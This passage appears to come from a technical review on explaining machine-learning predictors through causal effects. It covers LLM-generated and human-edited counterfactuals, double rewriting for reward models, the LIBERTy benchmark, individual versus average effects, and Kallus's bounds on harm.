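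Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, proved that averaging approximate counterfactuals gives an unbiased estimate of the causal concept effect, so in expectation the estimates rank concepts correctly by the size of their effects. But their definition of an approximate counterfactual requires the error in the model's output to have a mean of zero, so the theorem covers the random errors in the table and excludes the other two kinds by assumption.

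The mean-zero condition also concerns outputs rather than texts. A language model might make reviews slightly too warm as often as slightly too cold. If the correct review would score 0.98 on a scale that ends at 1, extra warmth can add at most 0.02 while extra coldness can subtract much more, so the errors in the score would not cancel even though the errors in tone would.

### Two estimates from one image generator

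Goyal and colleagues tested both kinds of comparison on images. They used a conditional variational autoencoder, a learned encoder and generator that both also receive the image's class and concept value. They estimated the causal concept effect in two ways:

- **Noise from the prior.** Draw random noise, generate one image with the concept and one without it from the same noise and class, and compare the classifier's outputs.
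- **Encoded images.** Infer the noise of a real image, generate a version with the concept flipped, and compare the classifier's output for this version with its output for the real image.

Encoding also gives an individual effect for each image. One classifier was trained on data in which women usually wore glasses and men usually did not. For a photograph of someone in glasses, it assigned a probability of 0.88 that the person was a woman. For the generated version without glasses, the probability was 0.40, so the individual effect was 0.48.

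To find the true effects, Goyal and colleagues built datasets in which they could change the concept directly. The first contained images of a single bar, either horizontal or vertical and either red or green. The classifier had to predict the orientation, and colour was the concept. In the second, called COCO-Miniplaces, they pasted an object into pictures of bathrooms and showers. In the third, each handwritten digit had a typical colour. The percentages in the table show how often the concept occurred in each of the two classes. The last column is the plain difference in average output between images with and without the concept.

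| Dataset | True effect | Noise from the prior | Encoded images | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bars, 98% and 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| Bars, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Bars, 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Scenes, 60% and 40% | 0.130 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.230 |
| Scenes, 95% and 5% | 0.604 | 0.543 | 0.262 | 0.791 |
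| Scenes, 99% and 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 |
| Scenes, 99% and 50% | 0.328 | 0.310 | 0.291 | 0.490 |
| Digits, strongest colour bias | 0.094 | 0.097 | 0.099 | 0.154 |
| Digits, weakest colour bias | 0.058 | 0.061 | 0.062 | 0.118 |

Drawing noise from the prior gave an estimate within about 0.06 of the truth every time. Encoding worked as well on the digits, but it recovered only about half the true effect where the concept appeared almost entirely in one class. If the errors were random, averages over a whole test set would not all be off in the same direction, so the errors must be mostly systematic.

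The difference between the two comparisons may explain part of the gap, though this is an inference that Goyal and colleagues did not test. Suppose generated bars are easier to classify than real ones, so that the score for "horizontal" is 0.28 higher for a generated horizontal bar and 0.28 lower for a generated vertical one. With noise from the prior, both images in a pair are generated and have the same orientation, so the shift cancels. With encoding, only one image is generated. Nearly all red bars are horizontal, so their generated green versions score 0.28 too high. Nearly all green bars are vertical, so their generated red versions score 0.28 too low. Both errors make the effect of red look smaller, reducing the estimate from 0.58 to 0.30.

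There are two other possible explanations. The encoder may store some of the bar's colour in the noise, in which case flipping the concept would not change the colour completely. The averaging identity also requires the encoder's pooled noise to match the prior, and it may not. To distinguish these explanations from the effect of comparing real images with generated ones, one could generate both versions of each image from its inferred noise, one with its original colour and one with the other. If the estimate rose to 0.58, the comparison between real and generated images would be the cause.

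Goyal and colleagues also studied photographs of celebrities, for which nobody knows the true effects. They trained classifiers to tell men from women and estimated how much blonde hair affected the output, using another image generator, StarGAN, as the reference. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men in the training data were blonde, the estimated effect was 0.523 with StarGAN, 0.513 with encoding and 0.585 with noise from the prior. Encoding seems better here, but the StarGAN figure also comes from comparing real photographs with generated ones, so the two may agree because they share an error.

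### Rewriting twice

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score a language model's responses to guide its training. To measure the effect of an attribute such as positive sentiment, they had GPT-4o rewrite each response with the opposite sentiment, then rewrite the result with the original sentiment. They compared the rewards for the two rewrites and did not use the reward for the original response, so both sides of the comparison were generated text.

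In one test, the attribute was whether a film review begins with a vowel, which should hardly affect the reward. The researchers added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. GPT-4o tends to correct typos even when instructed to change only the attribute. The table shows the rewards for two of the reviews and the implied effects of an initial vowel.

| Original review | Reward for original | Rewritten once | Rewritten twice | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two rewrites |
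|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Begins with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

The average effect for these two reviews is −1.0 with one rewrite and −0.05 with two. The same pattern appeared in the full dataset. As the researchers added more typos, the estimate from single rewrites and the plain difference between the two groups of reviews both became more negative, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to zero.

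Reber and colleagues proved that the method is unbiased under two assumptions. Let W be the attribute, Z everything that rewriting doesn't change, and V everything besides W that rewriting may change, such as spelling.

1. After a rewrite, V follows the same distribution whichever way the rewrite changed W.
2. The reward is a sum of two separate parts, R₁(W, Z) + R₂(V).

For a response that starts with W=1, the expected difference between the second and first rewrites is then

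R₁(1, Z) + E[R₂(V)] − R₁(0, Z) − E[R₂(V)] = R₁(1, Z) − R₁(0, Z),

which is the true effect for that response. If typos cost more reward in positive reviews than in negative ones, the second assumption fails. The method would then measure the effect of sentiment in reviews without typos, which is not the effect in the reviews as people wrote them.

The first assumption also implies that a second rewrite does not change V any further on average. If each rewrite makes a text more polished, the second rewrite raises the reward by δ. The estimated effect is then too high by δ for responses that start with W=1 and too low by δ for those that start with W=0. These errors cancel in the overall average if the two groups are the same size, but the average within each group is still off by δ.

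In another test, the researchers used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and measured the effect of length, which should again be near zero. They varied the correlation between length and sentiment in the data from none to perfect. The estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero, the estimate from single rewriting drifted slightly downwards, and the plain difference between long and short reviews changed a lot.

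Corrections of this kind can change conclusions about real reward models. Plain differences gave much larger effects than double rewriting for length, complexity and helpfulness. One company had designed a reward model to remove several biases of an earlier one, including a preference for long answers. Double rewriting suggested that the redesign had helped less than the plain differences implied and might have made the model penalise complexity.

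Rewriting twice can also change what the attribute means. One response labelled negative in the researchers' data called bouillabaisse a great example of a seafood soup. The positive rewrite called it "wonderful", and the second rewrite called it "disappointing". The rewards for the original and the two rewrites were 0.100, 0.102 and 0.051. A single rewrite gives an effect of 0.002 and a double rewrite gives 0.052, because GPT-4o's second rewrite was much more negative than the original. Reber and colleagues avoided datasets in which many responses had no clear sentiment.

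### Reviews edited by people

Abraham and colleagues had crowdworkers write the counterfactuals. They started with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and asked the workers to change what each review said about the food, service, ambiance or noise, leaving everything else the same. For a review that praised the lobster and decor but complained about a rude waiter, one worker might make the waiter friendly and another might remove any mention of him. The resulting dataset had 15,089 texts. Five other workers then labelled each aspect of each text and gave the text an overall rating of one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

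The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict the star ratings. The next table shows how much human ratings and BERT's predictions changed on average when an aspect went from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Change in human rating | Change in BERT's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT reacted to service and ambiance more strongly than people did, so using their effect on Ŷ as an estimate of their effect on Y would overstate the effect on Y.

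They then used the edited reviews to test six published explanation methods. The true individual effect was the change in BERT's output between two versions of a review, and a method's error was the distance between its estimate and this change. They also tested a simple baseline that finds a different customer's review with the desired combination of aspects and uses it as the counterfactual. This baseline was the best method overall, and only two of the six equalled it on any of the three distance measures. The comparison was slightly uneven because the baseline used information about the desired change that some of the other methods did not have.

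Scores that average the distance between estimated and true effects do not show whether errors cancel, since distances are never negative. Suppose the true effect is 0.4 for each of two reviews and a method estimates 0.1 and 0.7. The average distance is 0.3, but the estimated average effect is correct. Another method that estimates 0.2 both times has a smaller average distance, 0.2, but underestimates the average effect by half. A benchmark of individual errors could therefore rank the methods in the wrong order for someone who wants only the average effect.

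### Language models against matching

Gat and colleagues used the same reviews to compare counterfactuals written by language models with matching, which uses a real text from a collection as the counterfactual. They made 24 kinds of change to the reviews and explained five sentiment models. The table shows how far the estimated effects were, on average, from the effects of the human edits, using either one counterfactual per review or the average of ten.

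| Source of the counterfactual | One per review | Ten per review |
|---|---|---|
| T5, a small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, shown no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching, with a measure of similarity trained for the task | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching on predicted aspects | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the desired value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

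Language models came much closer to the human edits than matching did. Matching was up to a thousand times faster, and it beat the language models when the collection it searched included the human edits, though that would not happen in practice.

Using ten counterfactuals reduced the error for every method, which Gat and colleagues attribute to lower variance. For one of the sentiment models, the Euclidean distance for ChatGPT with examples fell from 0.42 to 0.38. If the ten errors had been independent with a mean of zero, it would have fallen to 0.13. Most of the error must therefore have been shared by all ten versions or have come from the human edits used as the reference.

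Language models can also misjudge what else a change would affect. Gat and colleagues describe a patient who reports a bad cough and a sore throat. Coughing can cause a sore throat, so a milder cough might mean a less painful throat. They asked GPT-4 to make the cough milder and told it that this could affect the throat. One version left the throat almost as painful as before, and another made it only slightly sore. An average over many versions would reflect how often the throat improves in GPT-4's versions, which could differ from how often it improves in real patients, just as the lender's language model gave savings to too many people with jobs. Gat and colleagues suggest reweighting the versions to match the right probabilities, but this requires knowing those probabilities.

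### A benchmark with known equations

In January 2026, Toker, Calderon and colleagues published *LIBERTy*, a benchmark that does not depend on human edits. They wrote an SCM for each of three artificial worlds: interviews with nurses about their work, forum posts by patients, and personal statements by job applicants. In the first, for example, a nurse's years of experience depend on age and a noise term. GPT-4o turns each set of concept values into a text, using a randomly chosen persona and a template based on a particular writing style. It always picks the most likely next token, so the same inputs should produce the same text.

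The researchers make a counterfactual by applying the three-step procedure to the concepts and having GPT-4o write the text again with the same persona and template. The result is the exact structural counterfactual within the artificial world. Unlike the edits to restaurant reviews, it includes effects that pass through other concepts.

They tested explanations of five models, including three they had trained on the artificial data. Their first score is the average distance from the true individual effect. The second, order-faithfulness, is the share of comparisons in which a method correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect on an output. They computed a local version for individual texts and a global version that ranks the concepts by their average effects. The table shows averages over the five models.

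| Method | Local error | Local order | Global order, nurses | Global order, patients | Global order, applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals written by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Matching, similarity from a model trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
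| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general text similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.65 |

This reverses the result for restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues think language models did well on the reviews because they edit much as people do, changing as few words as possible. In the artificial worlds, a change to one concept can alter others according to equations that Gemini had never seen. Matching uses real examples from the same world, which reflect those equations.

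The best matching method also had the advantage of measuring similarity with a DeBERTa model trained to predict the same outcomes as the models under study. Its error was lowest, at 0.16, when the model under study was also a DeBERTa. For GPT-4o, the method's error was 0.48, compared with 0.58 for the generated counterfactuals. When GPT-4o judged job applicants, the generated counterfactuals had the smaller error, 0.43 against 0.50, and also ranked the concepts better.

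The choice of prompt made little difference. Toker and colleagues used a prompt that told Gemini which concepts to hold fixed and which might respond, and they describe it as the best of four. In their comparison on job applicants, another prompt had a slightly lower error (0.54 instead of 0.57), but this was still much higher than the error of the best matching method.

The global scores are the benchmark's best evidence on whether errors cancel. With nurses, the generated counterfactuals were poor for individual texts but ranked concepts by average effect almost as well as some of the matching methods, so many of their errors may have cancelled. With patients, the global ranking was no better than guessing, which suggests that some errors did not cancel. These comparisons are rough, because the local and global scores rank different things. Each of these two worlds also has only seven concepts,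 which make 21 pairs, so one misordered pair changes a model's score by almost 0.05.

A method can have a good global score and still get the sizes of the effects wrong. A method that halved every effect, as Goyal and colleagues' encoding method roughly did for strongly biased bars, would still rank the concepts perfectly. Even the ranking of the most important concepts was sometimes wrong. Gender, department and age had the largest effects on one model's predictions of violence against nurses, but the best matching method put seniority in the top three instead of department, and the generated counterfactuals put race there.

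The benchmark can also rank the models under study by how closely the changes in their outputs match the true effects in the artificial world. A small Qwen model trained on the data came closest. Changing a nurse's gender changed its output probabilities by a total of 1.31, compared with a true effect on the outcome of 1.27, while GPT-4o's changed by 0.59. Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's later training made it less sensitive to demographic facts.

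The language models that wrote the counterfactuals in these studies are now old, and newer ones may make fewer accidental changes. But improving a model's writing would not give it information about how often people in a particular population would save if they had jobs.

### Checks for errors that do not cancel

Goyal and colleagues proposed two tests for when the true effect is unknown. The first estimates the effect of a concept that cannot matter, such as a label assigned to images by coin flip. On the coloured digits, the estimate was 0.003. It may have been above zero because the score for digits averages absolute changes, so random errors add up instead of cancelling. That could also explain why both of their methods overestimated the effect of colour by 0.002 to 0.005 in all seven digit datasets.

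A method can pass this test and still get real effects badly wrong. Encoding gave exactly 0.00 for the bars whose colour did not matter, but 0.30 where the true effect was 0.58. The second test therefore uses a concept that must have a large effect, the class itself. Changing the digit produced an effect of 0.152 out of a maximum of 0.2. This second test would reveal a generator that barely changes the image, but it is only a rough check because the correct value is somewhere below 0.2. Goyal and colleagues say that failing either test strongly suggests that an estimate is wrong, but passing both does not show that it is right.

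Another check is to rewrite a text back to its original attribute value. If the rewrites changed only the attribute, the restored texts would have the same distribution of rewards as the originals. Reber and colleagues found that the distributions differed, which shows that relying on a single rewrite would be risky. They also varied how strongly the attribute correlated with another attribute in the data, as in the test with length and sentiment. If the estimate changes with this correlation, it probably includes the effect of the other attribute, unless the true effect differs between the kinds of text.

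Both checks can miss an error that is added and removed along with the attribute. Suppose a language model adds 20 words whenever it makes a review positive and removes 20 whenever it makes one negative. If the reward rises by 0.001 per word, every estimate of the effect of sentiment is 0.02 too high. Rewriting the review back restores its original length, and the error is the same in every mix of data. Double rewriting does not remove the error either, because only one of the two versions has the extra words.

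An analyst can look for such errors by measuring other properties of the two versions. Gat and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise the aspects of a review and used them to discard generated texts in which the wrong aspect had changed, though only when preparing data for their matching method. Abraham and colleagues had people label every aspect of every edited review. These checks find only changes in properties that someone chose to measure. A test on data with a known, non-zero effect, such as the bars and the pasted objects, can also reveal unanticipated errors, but the generator may make different errors on real photographs or letters.

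## Whether an average effect answers the question

In the lender example, a steady job raises the average score by 0.25, but no applicant's score would rise by that amount. If a job never reduces savings, the 30% of applicants who save only with a job would score 0.60 higher with one, and the other 70% would score 0.10 higher. If some people stopped saving when they got a job, their scores would fall by 0.40. Even a perfectly estimated average may therefore not show how X affects individual outputs.

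### Effects that cancel

Suppose X and the noise U are each 0 or 1, and a fair coin determines U. A "copying" predictor outputs U and ignores X. A "mismatch" predictor outputs 1 exactly when X and U differ, so it outputs U under do(X=0) and 1 − U under do(X=1). Both predictors output 1 half the time whatever X is, so for both of them

E[Ŷ|do(X=1)] − E[Ŷ|do(X=0)] = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

Yet changing X reverses every output of the mismatch predictor. Half of the outputs rise by 1 and half fall by 1, so the average effect is zero. We can't distinguish the two predictors from an experiment that records only X and the output. We could distinguish them by running one case twice, changing X but keeping U the same.

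*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) describes the same problem in website tests. A company randomly shows each user one of two versions of a page, and half of those shown each version click. Switching versions might affect nobody, or it might make half the users start clicking and the other half stop. Kallus therefore argues that an average effect of zero doesn't show that a change is harmless.

A well-known example from Goldstein and colleagues shows how this affects partial dependence plots, which average the individual (ICE) curves. They generated 1,000 cases from the equation

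Y = 0.2X₁ − 5X₂ + 10X₂ · 1[X₃ ≥ 0] + noise,

where the inputs are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and 1[X₃ ≥ 0] equals 1 if X₃ is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. Y falls by 5 per unit of X₂ when X₃ is negative and rises by 5 per unit when it is not. They trained a model on these cases and plotted its dependence on X₂. The partial dependence plot was almost flat, while the individual curves formed a cross, with some rising steadily and others falling.

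Ranking inputs by how much their average curves vary gives badly wrong results for this example. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, propose calculating the standard deviation of each individual curve and averaging the results. They applied both measures to Goldstein and colleagues' equation without the noise.

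| Input | Standard deviation of the average curve | Average standard deviation of the individual curves |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.116 | 0.116 |
| X₂ | 0.003 | 2.908 |
| X₃ | 0.010 | 2.505 |

X₁ seems by far the most important input if one averages first, and by far the least important if one measures each curve first.

Palar and colleagues also look for interactions between inputs by checking whether the standard deviation differs from curve to curve. This check fails for X₂, because a line that rises by 5 per unit has the same standard deviation as one that falls by 5 per unit. They acknowledge the problem and recommend looking at the curves as well, but a plot of hundreds of curves is hard to read. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) calls this the "spaghetti plot" problem and points out that anyone who reduces the curves to a single summary has to choose and justify a method.

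### Averaging over a different population

The plot for X₂ is flat only because X₃ is negative in half the cases. If X₃ were negative in 20% of cases, the average slope would be 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3, and if it were negative in 80%, the slope would be −3. The same predictor can have a positive, negative or zero average effect, depending on which cases the analyst uses. Loftus and colleagues point out that the data used to explain a predictor need not be the data that trained it, and that the explanation depends on both the predictor and the data chosen.

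The lender's figure of 0.25 is also an average over a particular population. In the earlier split by family background, a job raises the savings rate from 0% to 40% in families that never saved and from 60% to 80% in the others. A job then raises the average score by 0.30 in the first group and by 0.20 in the second. The table shows the results of using the same predictor in towns with different mixes of families.

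| Applicants from families that never saved | Average score if nobody had a job | Average score if everyone had a job | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.28 |

An analyst can work out the figures for a new town by reweighting the results for the two kinds of family, as long as a job affects each kind the same way there as in the original data. If people in the new town save less for an unrecorded reason, such as higher rents, the reweighted figures will be wrong.

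Overwriting the employment field would still add 0.10 to the average in every town, because a job has the same weight in f for everyone. If that weight depended on another input, as the slope for X₂ does, the increase would also vary between towns.

### How many decisions would change

One can summarise the effect of a job on the lender's decisions in at least three ways:

- **The average effect** is the change in the approval rate if everyone had a job instead of nobody. It is 30 percentage points.
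- **A subgroup effect** is the same change within one group. It is 40 points for applicants whose families never saved and 20 points for the others.
- **The share of decisions that would change** counts every applicant who would be approved in one situation and refused in the other.

An experiment on jobs determines the average effect overall and in any subgroup whose membership a job could not have changed, such as people with a given family background.

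The share of decisions that would change depends on the coupling. Since the approval rate rises by 30 points, the applicants who gain approval must outnumber those who lose it by 30% of the population. If nobody loses approval, 30% of decisions change. If 30% lose it, 60% gain it and 90% of decisions change.

Kallus studied the share of people whom a change makes worse off. Let p₀ be the rate of good outcomes in a group without the change and p₁ the rate with it. The share made worse off is at least the larger of p₀ − p₁ and 0, and at most the smaller of p₀ and 1 − p₁. Averaging these limits over groups gives the narrowest range the data allow. For the lender, at most 10% of applicants can lose approval once family background is known, so between 30% and 50% of decisions would change. Kallus also proved that the range shrinks to a single number only if, for practically everyone affected,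 the recorded features make the outcome certain either with the change or without it.

The third LEWIS score of Galhotra and colleagues is also a share, but it counts changes in only one direction. For the copying and mismatch predictors, an experiment can show only that this score is between 0 and 0.5. The true score is 0 for the copying predictor and 0.5 for the mismatch predictor.

If the analyst assumes monotonicity, the score equals the average effect. For the mismatch predictor, that would give an exact but wrong answer of 0. The assumption is therefore most dangerous when the average effect is zero, because the analyst would wrongly conclude that there is no effect in any individual case.

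Even knowing that no final outcome would change may not be enough. In *Path-specific harm decomposition*, Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) give an example with two groups of equal size. In one group, a treatment's direct effect would turn a good outcome into a bad one, but its indirect effect, through an intermediate variable, reverses the change. In the other group, the direct effect is good and the indirect effect cancels it. The treatment changes no one's outcome, yet each path harms half the population.

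Yan and colleagues show that even randomised trials can't determine the share of people harmed through each path. But rerunning the lender's predictor gives each person's direct effect, so only the effect through savings remains uncertain.

### Averages within groups

When an average effect is flat, an analyst can divide the cases by an observed feature and average within each group, without modelling individual counterfactuals. In Goldstein and colleagues' example, dividing the cases by whether X₃ is negative gives one line with a slope of −5 and another with a slope of 5, and these slopes fully describe the effect of X₂.

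This also works on real data. Goldstein and colleagues trained a random forest on the Boston house prices and examined how its predictions depended on the age of an area's homes. The average curve was nearly flat, but when they coloured the individual curves by number of rooms, they saw that predicted prices tended to rise with age where homes had more rooms than the median, and to fall with age elsewhere.

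Goldstein and colleagues chose to group cases by number of rooms, but newer methods search for useful groups automatically. Different measures of importance often disagree about the same model, so *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) divides the cases into regions where such measures agree as closely as possible. One example includes the term 3X₁X₂, where X₂ is equally likely to be −1 or 1. For this term, a measure that considers X₁ alone gives an effect of zero, while one that takes the other inputs into account gives 3x₁x₂. The algorithm would split on X₂, and both measures would then give 3x₁ in one region and −3x₁ in the other.

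*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses individual curves to find the groups:

1. Shift each curve so that its average height is zero.
2. Measure how far the curves typically lie from their average.
3. Split the cases on whichever other input reduces this distance the most.
4. Repeat within each group until no split helps enough.

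For X₂ in the crossing-curves example, the typical distance is 5/√3, or about 2.9, and a single split on X₃ reduces it to zero.

The researchers built a new predictor with a separate curve for each of these groups. On bicycle rental data, the method split the effect of the hour by whether it was a working day. Rentals peaked during the morning and evening commutes on working days, and around midday on days off. A model with only one curve for the hour averages these two patterns. Using separate curves closed 83% of the gap in prediction error between a model with one curve per input and a model that also included interactions between pairs of inputs.

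A search that considers one split at a time can miss some patterns. Suppose X raises the output by 1 when two other inputs are equal and lowers it by 1 when they differ. Splitting on either of those inputs alone leaves rising and falling curves equally mixed in both groups, so the search stops, even though splitting on both would separate them completely.

Grouping cases can help even if nobody recorded U, the variable that matters. Suppose that, for the copying and mismatch predictors, a recorded feature W matches U in 90% of cases. The next table shows Kallus's limits for an experiment on X, with and without W.

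| | Copying predictor | Mismatch predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of X | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of X when W = 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Effect of X when W = 1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Share of outputs that change, from the experiment alone | 0–100% | 0–100% |
| Share of outputs that change, using W as well | 0–20% | 80–100% |
| True share | 0% | 100% |

With W, the experiment easily distinguishes the two predictors and does not require inferring U for any case. This is a strong argument for estimating the effects of interventions within groups before trying to model individuals.

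The remaining uncertainty of 20 percentage points comes from the cases where W and U differ. Yan and colleagues explain that finer groups do not remove the problem entirely, because a subgroup effect still compares two averages and does not show how often the same individual would do worse. Kallus adds that giving each group the option that is better for it on average may still harm some members of the group.

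How much this matters depends on where the differences between cases come from. If they come from the inputs to a deterministic predictor, the analyst can keep dividing the cases until everyone in a group has the same other inputs. The group average is then the individual curve. If they come from how people respond to having a job, no lender is likely to have recorded enough to predict every response. Small groups also give imprecise estimates. If an experiment gives jobs to 50 of the 100 people in a group and the approval rates are near 50%, the estimated effect has a standard error of 10 percentage points.

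### A policy, an audit and a complaint

A government deciding whether to give everyone a job usually needs the average effect over the people the policy would reach. With 10,000 applicants like the lender's, the policy would add 3,000 approvals, whatever the coupling. If the government plans to help only people who are out of work, it should average over them instead.

The average is not enough if the government considers losses worse than gains. Suppose it counts one lost approval as heavily as two gained ones. The policy is then worth 3,000 extra approvals if nobody loses approval, but nothing if 3,000 people lose it and 6,000 gain it. Using family background narrows the range to 2,000 to 3,000, which may be enough for a decision.

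An audit for discrimination needs more than the average effect. A predictor might score women under 40 0.1 lower than otherwise identical men, and women over 40 0.1 higher. If half the applicants are under 40, the average effect of gender is zero, but a woman of 30 who is refused because of her gender gains nothing from older women's higher scores. An auditor should therefore check the effect in subgroups and count how many decisions depend on gender. Rerunning the predictor with only gender changed gives that count for the direct effect of gender, but not for effects that pass through other inputs.

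A flat plot may also result from deliberate manipulation. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* shows that a partial dependence plot can look neutral while the model discriminates. *Model-agnostic auditing a lost cause?* warns more generally that methods that don't use an algorithm's internal structure have severe limitations when auditors use them to check fairness. A reassuring plot is therefore weak evidence that a predictor is fair, though a suspicious one is still a good reason to investigate.

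When one person complains, the answer has to be about that person. If the rejected applicant asks whether changing only the employment field on the lender's form would have changed the decision, rerunning the model gives the exact answer, which is no. If he asks whether he would have been approved had he actually had a job, the 30-point rise in the overall approval rate does not answer his question. The rate among people with similar backgrounds might be a reasonable guess, but another applicant with an identical record would get the same guess, even if a job would have led only one of them to save.
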